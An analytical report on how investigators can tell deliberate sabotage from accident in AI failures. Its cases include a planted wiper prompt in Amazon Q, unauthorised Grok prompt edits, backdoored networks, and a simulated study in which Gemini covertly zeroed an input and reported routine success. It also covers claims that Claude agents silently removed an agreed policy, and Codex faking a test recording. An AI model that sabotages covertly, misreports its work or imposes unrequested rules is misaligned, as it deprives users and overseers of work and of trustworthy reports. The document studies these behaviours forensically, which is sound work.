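In July 2025, a hacker planted an instruction in the Visual Studio Code extension of Amazon Q, a programming assistant, directing the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. 404 Media revealed in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* that Amazon then shipped the compromised extension to customers. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), Amazon released this version on July 17, and people had installed the extension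 more than 964,000 times in total. Fortune (2025) reports that the compromised version was available for two days.

The evidence that an outsider deliberately inserted the order to wipe a computer is unusually good. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that public logs date the insertion to July 13 and show the alias behind it. Somebody also claimed responsibility. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the insertion to an outside "threat actor" who used an access token with excessive permissions. The content of the order is also hard to explain as an accident.

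The hacker's intent is less clear. They told 404 Media that they had made the instruction defective on purpose, to expose Amazon's "security theater". AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, which is consistent with either a deliberate defect or a failed attack. The cause was deliberate in both cases, because shipping a destructive instruction to customers was already a failure, and the hacker intended that to happen. Calling it sabotage is more doubtful, since a hacker who meant it as a warning would have needed someone to notice it.

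The token's excessive permissions were an unintended contributing cause. Catching this hacker without replacing the token would have left the extension open to other attackers, so a root-cause analysis is not complete once it has found a deliberate cause.

### An insider: ByteDance

In October 2024, TikTok's parent company ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model. The reporter Wency Chen writes that the intern was on the advertising technology team, and that ByteDance reported the misconduct to industry associations and the intern's university.

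ByteDance disputed the scale of the damage, saying that the interference had affected a research project but no commercial projects, online services or large language models. The headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*, put the damage at $10 million, but ByteDance called such figures exaggerated. The company also denied that the intern had disrupted 8,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, according to Computing's *ByteDance fires intern for sabotage of AI project*.

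The public evidence for the attribution is mostly ByteDance's own account. Quinn's *ByteDance Sacks Intern After AI Interference* reports that the intern was apparently motivated by dissatisfaction with how the company allocated its resources. it-daily's *Alleged damage of 10 million dollars* describes a recording, supposedly of the intern admitting to uploading malicious code, but someone published a page on the same day calling the recording a fake.

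ByteDance was probably right to blame a saboteur on its staff, because it could examine its own training systems and had little to gain by inventing one. Its denials about the damage are weaker evidence, because it had an obvious interest in making them. The company's statement, as reported, also did not explain how it ruled out a careless mistake.

### An insider or the operator: Grok

xAI has explained three episodes of misconduct by its chatbot Grok in two different ways. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) covers February and May 2025, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* covers July.

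| Month | What Grok did | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| February | Stopped naming Elon Musk, xAI's owner, and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation | A former OpenAI employee had changed the prompt |
| May | Brought up an alleged white genocide in unrelated conversations | Someone had changed the prompt without authorisation |
| July | Posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler | A code update had brought obsolete instructions back into use |

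xAI said that someone made the edit at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, and admitted that this person had bypassed its review process. It did not identify the person (Neowin, 2025). Some of Grok's replies to users included the claim that it had instructions to treat the genocide as real, but a chatbot's account of its own prompt is weak evidence.

Somebody almost certainly made the May edit on purpose, since an accident is unlikely to produce an instruction about one political controversy. Only xAI can document whether it authorised the edit or a rogue insider acted without permission. The Decoder is sceptical of the rogue-insider account because the edits suited Musk's publicly stated views, and because in April Grok still did not repeat its criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. But later training could have softened Grok's answers, and an employee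 might share Musk's views without having orders from him. xAI's account was also embarrassing for the company, which had to admit that its controls had failed twice in three months. Outsiders can now inspect Grok's prompts, which xAI has since published, but they don't show who made the May edit.

Even if the edit was deliberate, its results may not have been. The editor presumably wanted Grok to take a position when users raised the subject, not to bring up South Africa in reply to a picture of a dog. On May 15, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this was an unintended effect of an instruction to distrust mainstream narratives.

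The code update may not be the only cause of Grok's July posts. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had also just changed Grok's public instructions, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Both changes could have contributed. xAI said the code update took effect at about 11 p.m. on July 7 (quoted in The Post Millennial, 2025), and the worst posts came the next day. Writing the new instruction was deliberate, but nothing public suggests that anyone wanted Grok to praise Hitler. If someone at xAI saw that risk and ignored it, that would be recklessness in the *Model Penal Code*'s terms.

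### A developer: systems that are "malicious by design"

In the Grok and Amazon Q cases, the offending instruction was in text that people could read. A developer can also train a system to do harm, and then the code looks normal because the harmful behaviour is in the weights. *Towards AI forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2023) calls a system "malicious by design" if someone has trained, designed or changed it to behave maliciously. Its hypothetical example is a drone that films football matches by following the referee. A malicious version also recognises one player's shirt number and drops on that player near the sideline, so that the attack looks like an accident.

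Ordinary tests may not reveal such a system. In another of their experiments, a drone's vision network had to recognise where to drop a parcel. Clean networks misclassified 40% of the normal examples for that action. When the attacker replaced those examples with malicious ones, the error rose to 99%, which any test would catch. When the attacker kept the normal examples and added malicious ones, the error was 42%, close to that of a clean network.

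Schneider and Breitinger therefore examined the internal signals of the football drone's network. For each of 500 groups of signals, they collected the six images that activated it most strongly and checked how many showed a suspicious shirt number. The average score in the top layers was 5.0% for malicious networks and zero for clean ones. But when the drone's legitimate job also required it to read shirt numbers, the scores were 1.3% for malicious networks and 0.4% for clean ones. In that case, an investigator needs a clean network for comparison and often has to build one.

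This method can show that a network has learned something suspicious, but not why. Schneider and Breitinger give the example of a self-driving car trained on an image of a person on a crossing, labelled "accelerate". One such image is probably a labelling mistake, and even thousands could come from one faulty script. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, want investigators to establish malicious intent separately and to identify who made the model, using evidence such as the dataset's history of changes. In all these cases, the actor is the person who trained the system, and the system is only a tool.

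### Can an AI system commit sabotage?

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe conduct that looks very much like sabotage by a model. In a simulated job at an AI company, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project lead overruled it. Gemini reasoned that if it openly cancelled the run, staff would restart it. Gemini instead secretly replaced a key input with zeros, so the run finished normally without doing what the team wanted, and then reported a routine success. It admitted the change only when the lead asked direct questions.

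Gemini intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. Eleven other models together intervened covertly in only one of 220 runs, although all of them sometimes intervened openly.

If a deliberate cause requires a represented goal, then whether Gemini's actions were deliberate depends on what was happening inside it. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses Duff's definition of intent, under which an agent wants an outcome, believes that the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Judging by its written reasoning, Gemini meets all three conditions, but this holds only if the reasoning reflects what drove its actions. The same paper considers simpler agents that learn which actions earn rewards without any model of the world. It describes desires in these agents as plausible but suggests that calling anything in them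 a belief may stretch the word too far.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares studies of scheming by AI models to work from the 1970s, when researchers believed that apes were learning sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with a chimp called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. The paper argues that research on scheming has similar weaknesses, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and language that presupposes a mind. It does not rule out scheming, but it urges researchers to test more ordinary explanations first.

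One less dramatic explanation is that Gemini was playing a role. Lynch and colleagues wrote its objection and its defeat into the story, and they had searched for scenarios that produced failures. Gemini mentioned in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It acted covertly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, so the suspicion made little visible difference, though 20 runs are too few to be sure.

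The rival view relies on behaviour. One version of Ward and colleagues' test needs no access to beliefs. Researchers guarantee the outcome, rerun the system, and see whether it acts differently. GPT-4 urged a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help and would not advise on aspirin. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it gave the advice, which suggests it had been aiming to get an ambulance sent. By contrast, a game-playing agent that seemed to be after a coin still ran to the end of the level when researchers put the coin in front of it.

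The behavioural test can wrongly attribute intent. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Because GPT-4 stopped helping once the user claimed to have this knowledge, the test implies that it had intended the user to learn. GPT-4 probably refused because the extra sentence made the danger clearer. The test also attributes intent to a thermostat, which stops heating when something else warms the room. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and belief-based versions agree for an agent that always chooses what is best for it and changes its choice only when the alternative is strictly better. Language models meet these conditions only roughly.

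For an investigation, goal-directed behaviour should count as sabotage if the system also hides it and the hiding depends on who is watching. This excludes simple goal-directed devices such as thermostats. An investigator could rerun Gemini's scenario with the experiment already cancelled, and again with a lead who welcomes objections. If the tampering stopped in the first case and the secrecy in the second, the company would know enough to restrict the model's access, whatever its inner life is like. Deciding whether the model is guilty is a separate question. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) discusses proposals that an AI could have the guilty mind a crime requires, but one of them concerns older systems with explicitly programmed goals and plans, which language models lack.

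The Claude models that broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests are a useful contrast. Mythos 5 meant to break in, because it was looking for secret information it had been assigned to find, but it disregarded evidence that its target was real. Anthropic found several places where the model responded to such evidence by remarking that its plan would succeed either way. This is close to the *Model Penal Code*'s conscious disregard of a risk, and Anthropic calls the conduct reckless. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the task, so on the evidence so far this was not sabotage.

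### The signs of intent

A sign of intent is only as good as accidents are unlikely to produce it, and accidents can produce every common one.

Concealment is the most persuasive sign that a cause is deliberate, but many faults are silent. The Codex fault of October 2025 slowed programs down without an error message, and a leftover file of zeros could have spoiled Gemini's experiment just as silently. An act whose only use is to hide something is stronger evidence. Gemini considered mentioning the zeros in its report and decided against it.

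Accidents can also look targeted. The routing bug of August 2025 repeatedly affected the same Claude users because their requests kept going to the same servers. Who an accident affects depends on technical properties such as the server, the language or the software version. Suspicion should grow when the victims have none of these in common but share something that only a person would care about, like working for a rival team.

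Timing is weaker evidence of intent than it seems. The July update to Grok, which xAI presents as a mistake, went live at 11 p.m., so an edit at 3:15 a.m. may be less suspicious than it sounds. If a company releases software twice a day, almost any failure will come shortly after some change.

Motive and opportunity help identify a suspect once there is other evidence of a crime. Suppose 200 people can alter a training run, and 40 of them resent how the company allocates its computers. Those 40 people would have the same access and grievance if a failure were an accident, so their presence doesn't show that it was deliberate.

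A fault that continues after correction is stronger evidence of intent if the correction addressed the innocent explanation. When users told Grok that its remarks about South Africa were off topic, it apologised and then carried on. The faulty prompt behind this apparent defiance was still in force, and no user could change it. Suppose a careless engineer makes a certain mistake in one change out of 50 and a saboteur makes it in one out of two, a likelihood ratio of 25. If 1 in 1,000 such engineers is a saboteur, three independent mistakes in a row raise the probability of sabotage to 94%. But if the engineer has simply misunderstood something, the second and third mistakes follow from the first and add almost no evidence, so the probability is only about 2.4%. Explaining the mistake to the engineer removes that innocent explanation, so a repetition afterwards is much stronger evidence of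 sabotage.

A false account of a failure may come from haste, embarrassment or ignorance. In its first statement on Amazon Q, quoted by SC Media, AWS said only that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change. By July 25, 2025, it had acknowledged that the malicious code had gone out to customers. AWS may have been playing the incident down at first, or it may not have finished investigating. An account that changes with the audience is more suspicious. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers, although its answers were also inconsistent in other ways.

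### Hanlon's razor

Hanlon's razor is the maxim that one should not attribute to malice what stupidity can adequately explain. It is mostly sound as a statement about base rates, and a reasonable starting point even for the accusations that Claude sabotaged users' work. If careless mistakes outnumber sabotage by 999 to 1, evidence that fits both equally well leaves sabotage very improbable.

Hanlon's razor is the advice never to attribute to malice what is adequately explained by stupidity. Its weakness is the word "adequately", because stupidity can explain almost anything if nobody asks how probable the explanation is. If the prior odds are 999 to 1 against malice, malice becomes the better explanation once the evidence is more than 999 times as probable under malice as under stupidity. The instruction in Amazon Q easily passes that threshold, but few other pieces of evidence do. The prior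 odds also vary with the situation, so the razor is a poor guide when, for example, an employee has just lost a bitter dispute and still has access to the system.

Inferring that a failure was an accident because it looks like one is least reliable against saboteurs who expect investigators to reason this way. Suppose 1 in 1,000 failures is sabotage, and that 99% of accidents look like accidents, but so do 90% of acts of sabotage because saboteurs disguise them. Finding that a failure looks like an accident then lowers the probability of sabotage only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,100. The investigator's confidence that it was an accident comes almost entirely from the estimated base rate of sabotage, which is too low if earlier saboteurs escaped notice in the same way.

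Hanlon's razor also covers only two explanations, malice and stupidity, and leaves out recklessness. Anthropic first judged its models' attacks to be closer to operational failures, which is the charitable reading under the razor, and there was no sign of malice. But it later concluded that the models had been reckless, which calls for changes to their training as well as to the test set-up.

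## The dispute over whether Claude sabotaged users' work

In the spring of 2026, users complained about Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its own product. In the last week of November, several developers went further and accused Claude of damaging their work on purpose. Some of them published evidence of intent.

### The accusations and the reply

Pietro Schirano, the head of the company MagicPath, started the dispute on November 24 with a post on X. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, quotes his claim that Claude models used for machine-learning research will "try to sabotage the work at every stage". Schirano, who once did contract work for Anthropic, had built an add-on called DoNotSabotage that hands such work to OpenAI's or Google's models instead.

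Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team replied the next day that the company does not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", meaning while it runs the model for users. However, it had limited some research skills of its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, during training.

Late on November 26, US time, a developer who posts as Astropulse compared two image models trained on his own work. According to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026), he had built one with Claude and trained it for 24,000 steps, and had built the other with Google's Gemini Neon and trained it for only 4,000. He presented the comparison as confirming Schirano's claim. He then had Gemini Neon audit his other projects, and reported that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched". Removing Claude's changes made the trained models run 1.6 times faster.

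Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking company Keeper, made a different complaint on November 27 and 28. Faisal (2026) reports in *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* that an audit by Gemini 4 Neon found rules in Keeper's production code that treated skin tone as a protected field, against the engineers' instructions. In a test Kozloski published, a member had marked light skin and blue eyes as very important, and the software discarded the whole entry, including the eye colour. By Keeper's count, about 6.5% of members who had written preferences about looks lost them. Kozloski also accused Claude of sabotaging a model that estimates IQ, but he was still assembling the evidence.

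He also published extracts from the company's Claude and Slack logs. He said they showed Claude making up its own moral rules and laundering them through subordinate agents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting. In the extract Pearl describes, the agent apparently agreed to add the racial matching policy, then removed it without reporting the removal.

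In a longer reply on the evening of November 27, Arbus wrote that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work" and that some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in the same reply he asked affected users to send in their session numbers, admitted to a mistake in June, and said that overcaution also occurs in Opus 5.5, which did not go through Fable 5.2's training limit.

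### The hidden safeguards of June 2026

The June episode is the accusers' best argument. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its system card (the technical document published with a new model) described safeguards on some research into large language models and said they would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic would make the answers to such requests less effective, rather than refuse the requests or pass them to another model. It would do this by altering the prompt, adding signals that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or retraining a small number of weights.

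Anthropic withdrew the hidden safeguards on June 10, after two days, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Arbus says the safeguards have since either blocked a request openly or passed it to another model with a notice.

For two days, some users could have received deliberately weakened answers that they couldn't distinguish from the model's best answers. An investigator should consider this when setting a prior probability of sabotage, because Anthropic had the means to degrade AI research secretly and had already used them on the kind of work Schirano described. On the other hand, Anthropic itself disclosed the June safeguards in a public document. If the November accusations are right, the company degraded users' work again a few months later, this time without telling anyone, and then denied it.

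Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, rejected Arbus's defence. *Claude-Sabotage* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports Sweeney's argument that a company commits sabotage if it silently degrades its model on tasks that compete with its own business. He considers an open refusal different, though not good. On this view, the company is at fault for hiding the degradation, whether it acted for safety or for profit.

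Sweeney's argument is hard to dispute for the June safeguards. Anthropic wanted those answers to be less effective, whatever its further purpose, and a weakened answer looked like an ordinary bad one. The disclosure in the system card counts for something, but users could not tell from it whether a particular answer was affected. The argument is less conclusive for November. Anthropic announced the Fable 5.2 limit when it launched the model, so that limit was not silent, and the two sides disagree about whether anything else degraded users' work.

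### Five explanations and what each predicts

The announced limit is fairly narrow. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic held back the skills that speed up AI development most directly, including improving the architecture of language models and optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. In these areas Fable 5.2 is about as good as Opus 5.5. The announcement explicitly exempts classical machine-learning research, programming with agents, and research into how models work internally.

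Besides this limit, the complaints could reflect sabotage that Anthropic trained into the model, overcaution, ordinary error, or unrequested initiative, in which an agent changes things nobody asked it to change because it takes them for improvements. Each explanation predicts something that the others do not:

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Trained sabotage | Claude spoils work that it can otherwise do well when the work would help a competitor, and hides the damage |
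| Limit in Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2 is no better than Opus 5.5 at kernels and language-model architecture, whatever the user's purpose, but keeps its lead elsewhere |
| Overcaution | The agent wrote itself a rule before the damage, and deleting the rule ends the behaviour |
| Unrequested initiative | The agent makes many unrequested changes, some of them useful, and stops when the user forbids additions |
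| Ordinary error | Mistakes become more common with the difficulty of the task, whatever its purpose, and other companies' models make similar ones |

More than one of the explanations can be true. For example, a training limit may also affect related skills, and Cornelißen points out that Anthropic cannot exclude effects on what users regard as ordinary machine-learning work. Some interruptions are documented and easy to recognise. When Anthropic's software blocks a request that might help to develop a competing model, the response includes a refusal code with the category "frontier_llm". Harmless machine-learning work can also trigger the block, but a user who finds this code knows that the failure was not hidden.

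### The comparison, the audits and the logs

Astropulse's comparison used one run per model. The result of a training run depends on early choices such as the learning rate, and an agent that chooses badly can waste 24,000 steps without meaning to. The step counts are also comparable only if both runs processed the same amount of data per step. Several runs with each agent would have shown whether Gemini was reliably better at this task. To show that Claude was holding back, he would also have needed to compare the agents on a similar task where Claude had no reason to hold back.

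The posts that spread are also a biased sample. If 1,000 developers each make one comparison, and chance produces an alarming gap 1% of the time, about ten will have an alarming result to post, and the other 990 will have little reason to post theirs.

The audits are weaker evidence than they seem. An auditor that reports sabotage in every codebase may also report it in innocent code. If it would flag 90% of innocent projects and all sabotaged ones, a positive report has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and five reports together reach 1.7 even if they are independent. A model told to look for sabotage will probably flag more innocent code than one told to look for defects. A fairer audit would mix Claude's code with code by people and other models, remove the names, and ask only for a list of defects. The speed-up of 1.6 times is better evidence because it was measured. It shows that Claude's changes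 slowed the software, but careless code could have had the same effect.

Ordinary error is common enough to explain many of the complaints. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether code is good enough to merge into real open-source projects. Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, finds that models have trouble inferring what users want and respecting unstated constraints. A developer who doesn't know the reason for a strange decision could easily mistake either failing for obstruction.

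Agents also give up. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) points out that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced together with Fable 5.2, quit without running an experiment in 63% of the research tests in its system card. This could frustrate a researcher as much as sabotage would. But the figure doesn't show why the model quit, and an experiment that never ran is much easier to notice than one that was quietly spoiled.

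Keeper's evidence is the strongest because it includes a test others can repeat and a count of the affected members. This evidence fits overcaution best. A dating service does not compete with Anthropic, so training against competitors would not explain the conduct, and many human engineers would also hesitate over a racial filter. The lost eye colours also suggest clumsiness, since a rule about skin tone would not require discarding them.

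"Overcaution" is nevertheless a mild word for what the logs appear to show, which is an agent agreeing to a policy and then removing it without telling its user. An agent that drops data under its own rule may not think to mention it, but secretly removing an agreed policy overrides the user. If the agent meant to do that, the cause was deliberate, even though Anthropic never trained it to act this way. Arbus's denial concerns only training, so it doesn't rule this out. Kozloski chose which logs to publish, and the others might change how the removal should be interpreted. Keeper could test for concealment by replaying the session with an added request to list every departure from the instructions. If the agent still left out the removal, the omission would be hard to explain as an oversight.

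### What a model's confession is worth

Schirano wrote that when he confronted Claude, it would admit that "it was a mistake" but not explain itself. Taken literally, this is an admission of error, not sabotage. Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, argued that such admissions prove nothing. After a long and disappointing session, a model nearly always apologises, even for correct decisions. If Claude apologises for 99% of its deliberate failures and 95% of its innocent ones, an apology has a likelihood ratio of only 1.04 in favour of a deliberate failure.

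A model's apology is weak evidence that it sabotaged a user's work, and its denial is equally weak evidence that it didn't. This is partly because a model asked about an earlier action bases its answer on the text in its context, which now includes the accusation. The replays of Mythos 5's attacks also showed that the reasons a model gives can have little influence on what it does.

Agents from other companies also give false accounts of their work. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, danluu describes asking OpenAI's Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named several wrong changes, then reported that a test had confirmed its latest candidate. When asked for a video, it falsely said that it lacked permission to record the full program, and supplied a convincing recording from a browser environment it had built to fake the bug.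 The next change it named was correct. OpenAI had nothing to gain from hampering this search, so conduct that looks like sabotage can occur without a commercial motive.

A confession can still help an investigator find other evidence. Arbus advises users to ask Claude to review and remove the rules it has made for itself. If Claude points to a written rule that predates the damage, that rule is good evidence of overcaution, and the user can delete it and see whether the behaviour ends. An investigator can also measure how readily a model confesses by accusing it of sabotaging work known to be sound and counting how often it apologises.

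### Xinya Du's experiment

Xinya Du (2026), in *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?*, avoided this problem by never relying on Claude's account of its own work. Du kept the model and the tasks the same and changed only what the agent learned about the use of its code. The first version of the study covered 295 sessions with Opus 5.5 and used three framings:

- the task alone
- the task with a statement that the code would become training data for a new model
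- the same statement with the addition that no human would review the output

The main task came from KernelBench, a set of problems in which the agent speeds up parts of a neural network by writing GPU kernels. A session succeeded only if the kernel compiled, gave correct results and ran faster than PyTorch, the standard software. On the first 8 network designs, the success rate fell from 0.92 with the task alone to 0.69 with the full framing, a relative drop of 25%. Sessions also took 42% to 62% more time and tool calls.

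The 20-minute time limit may explain some of that drop. Cornelißen reports that 39% of the sessions with the full framing reached the limit, compared with 5% of those without any framing. A session that ends before saving a kernel cannot pass. Of the seven interrupted sessions that had saved one, five passed.

Du then repeated the test on 36 other architectures, and the gap shrank to 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% worse to 11% better. If the framing made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 45% of the time. But the interval reaches the 25% drop of the first run, so the repetition does not rule out an effect that large. The ranking of the framings is more informative, because a model that puts in less effort when unobserved should do worst when told that no human will review the output, yet in the larger run the model did worse with the training-data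 statement alone.

In the second task, the agent had to find a bug that Du had planted in a training script for nanoGPT, a small language model. The agent found the fix in all 81 sessions. With the full framing, it took 5.7 turns on average instead of 4.8, while the median time stayed at about 91 seconds. The task was too easy to reveal a modest effect on quality. If the sessions were evenly divided, 27 had the full framing, and success in all 27 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

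Du thinks the results fit poorly with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, because Claude did more work when it learned about the training data. The extra work is evidence against the idea that Claude was saving effort, but it is weaker evidence against sabotage, which can take effort, as it did for Gemini in the simulated job that Lynch and colleagues devised. Du suggests that Claude may have used the additional turns to check its work, but does not settle on an explanation.

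The study had other weaknesses, most of which Du acknowledges. In the first KernelBench run, the checking script contained comments about the purpose of the study. These were the same under every framing, but they may have affected the agent differently depending on what else it had read. The study also lacked a comparable task unrelated to AI, so the extra effort might be Claude's response to any unusual remark about review. Finally, the accusers were building their own models, which differs slightly from writing code that somebody will later use as training data.

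Du has since extended the study. *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) describes an early December version with 855 sessions and a fourth framing, in which a staff engineer reviews every line of the training-data code and signs off by name. Comparing this framing with the one without human review tests directly whether supervision matters, which is useful because supervision should affect a saboteur more than a clumsy agent.

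### How to test Fable 5.2

None of the 295 sessions used Fable 5.2, so they cannot settle whether it sabotaged users' work. Even a perfect record for Opus 5.5 would not disprove the accusation against Fable 5.2, because Anthropic's limit on Fable 5.2 may have had unintended effects.

A better experiment would give the same tasks to Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and at least one model from another company. The tasks would fall into three groups of similar difficulty: kernels and language-model architecture, which fall under the limit; classical machine learning, which Anthropic exempts; and demanding programming unrelated to AI. Researchers would test each task with several stated purposes, such as a competitor's language model or a weather forecast, described in equally long passages. They would test each purpose with and without a promise of human review. Cornelißen recommends fresh sessions, identical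 tools and time limits, neutral file names, and separate records of quality and effort. The researchers should also log every refusal and every switch to another model to avoid counting visible safeguards as hidden ones.

If Fable 5.2 did well on kernels for the weather forecast and badly on the same kernels for the competitor, without refusing, neither the announced limit nor ordinary error would explain the difference. Overcaution might, if the agent had written itself a rule about competitors, so the researchers would have to look for such a rule, delete it and rerun the task. If Fable 5.2 did equally badly on kernels for every purpose, that would point to the limit, as long as it did no worse than Opus 5.5. If it did worse, the limit would have gone further than Anthropic announced.

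Such a study would have to be large. If the success rate is 0.92 without a framing and the true drop is 7%, detecting the drop in one model with 80% probability takes about 370 independent sessions for each framing. Showing that Fable 5.2 has this drop and Opus 5.5 has none takes about 650 sessions in each of four groups, or 2,600 in all. Repeated sessions on the same architecture are not fully independent, so even more would be needed.

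Varying the purpose that users state would not expose all sabotage, however, because training could have made Fable 5.2 spoil certain kinds of code whatever the user says about them. This might look like a lack of skill. To check, researchers could disguise the same calculation as part of a physics simulation and see whether the quality improves. The most direct test would compare Fable 5.2 with a version trained without the limit, which only Anthropic could provide.

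## Records, access and forensic investigation

As in the dispute over Claude, someone other than the investigator often holds the evidence about an AI failure, and usually has an interest in the investigation's result.

Forensic analysis of an AI system means reconstructing what happened from evidence whose origin and integrity the investigator can show. The findings have to withstand a challenge from a court, a regulator or the other side in a contract dispute, whereas ordinary debugging only has to convince the engineers who do it.

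### From a definition to a process

Baggili and Behzadan offered the first working definition of AI forensics in 2019. They treated it as a branch of digital forensics, which extracts legally usable evidence from computers. AI forensics should establish which events led to a failure and where they happened, whether anyone acted maliciously, who is responsible, and whether anyone could have prevented the failure.

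One standard for forensic findings about AI failures is the Daubert test, which US courts have used for expert evidence since 1993. A judge asks whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has a known error rate, whether it has been peer reviewed, and whether specialists accept it. A method with a known error rate can still be unreliable. For example, even the best tool for finding the step that decided the outcome of an agent's run is usually wrong.

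Research since then has mostly concerned single kinds of system or single techniques. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose to organise the field by what the investigator can reach. They divide an investigation into collecting evidence, preserving it, analysing it and reporting on it, and describe how each phase changes with the level of access:

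| Access | Typical investigator | Evidence within reach | What the investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The company that trained the model | Weights, training data and settings, as well as everything below | Whether the behaviour came from training |
| Grey-box | A company that uses another company's model | Prompts, logs, retrieved documents, tool calls | How the failure unfolded around the model, but not what happened inside it |
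| Black-box | A regulator who arrives afterwards | Inputs, outputs and timing | What the system does, but rarely why |

Real access is often patchier than this. An investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompt.

### One incident, three investigators

Dehghantanha and Homayoun follow an invented case through all three levels. A financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually carries out an unauthorised transaction. Somebody may have poisoned the data used for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), corrupted an entry in the document store the assistant uses, or planted instructions in its input. A model update or a weak check on the transaction tool could also be the cause.

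The firm has grey-box access. It saves its logs, prompts, customer histories and tool calls, and freezes a copy of the document store because the store changes as staff add documents. It then replays the inputs against the parts it controls. The suspicious entry in the store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the policy checks ran as configured. The firm reports, with medium confidence, how the failure passed through its own systems.

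The model's provider, which has white-box access, traces the steering to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate this finding as high confidence.

The regulator begins with black-box access, which means it has the harmful answers and whatever the firm hands over. By the time it starts testing, the provider has updated the model, so the regulator builds a surrogate that imitates the original based on its inputs and outputs. The surrogate lets it show that the harmful advice was systematic. The regulator cannot tell whether the cause lay in the model or in its inputs, so its confidence is low.

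The "high confidence" grade is a little too strong, given Dehghantanha and Homayoun's own warning that methods for tracing a behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce. In their example, the provider also finds the fault in its own data and admits it. A real provider would have the best evidence and the strongest reason to blame the firm's document store, so a regulator would need some way to check its account. They call their procedure "a first scaffold, not a validated standard", and nobody has yet tried it on a collection of real investigations.

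### What to collect first

Digital investigators collect the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order of volatility for AI systems, from the evidence that disappears fastest to the evidence that lasts longest:

1. the memory of the chips running the model, which new data may overwrite during a single request
2. the context window, meaning the full text that the model received
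3. network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. the working memory of the host computer
5. logs of requests and responses
6. the document store
7. saved traces of agents' actions, and the agents' stored memory
8. the model's weights
9. the training data and the history of how the developer assembled it

Investigators can usually recover the first three only if someone was recording them at the time. The last two may survive for years and are often the best evidence of where a behaviour came from, but the developer normally keeps them. The firm that first suffers the harm is therefore likely to find that the evidence it most needs no longer exists or is held by the developer.

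### The records that must already exist

Each kind of record helps to answer a different question about the cause:

| Record | Question |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and prompt, with the times they were in force | Did anything change shortly before the failure? |
| Full inputs, including retrieved documents | Did the model receive false information or planted instructions? |
| Tool calls with their arguments, results and times | What did the system do, and in what order? |
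| Access logs | Who could have made a change, and who made it? |
| Hashes of the weights and training data | Is this the same file that was in use at the time? |

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since somebody first computed the hash, but not that the file was sound at that point. A match is also worthless if the saboteur could have replaced both the file and the stored hash.

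Some earlier cases remain open because outsiders lack one of these records. For example, xAI's access logs should show who edited Grok's prompt in May 2025.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the term "model-version attestation" for a verifiable, timestamped link between an answer and the model version, settings, retrieved documents and serving conditions that produced it. Hardly anyone can produce such a record today. A version name alone would not be enough. During Claude's routing bug of August 2025, for example, a record containing only "Sonnet 4" would not have distinguished the affected answers from the rest.

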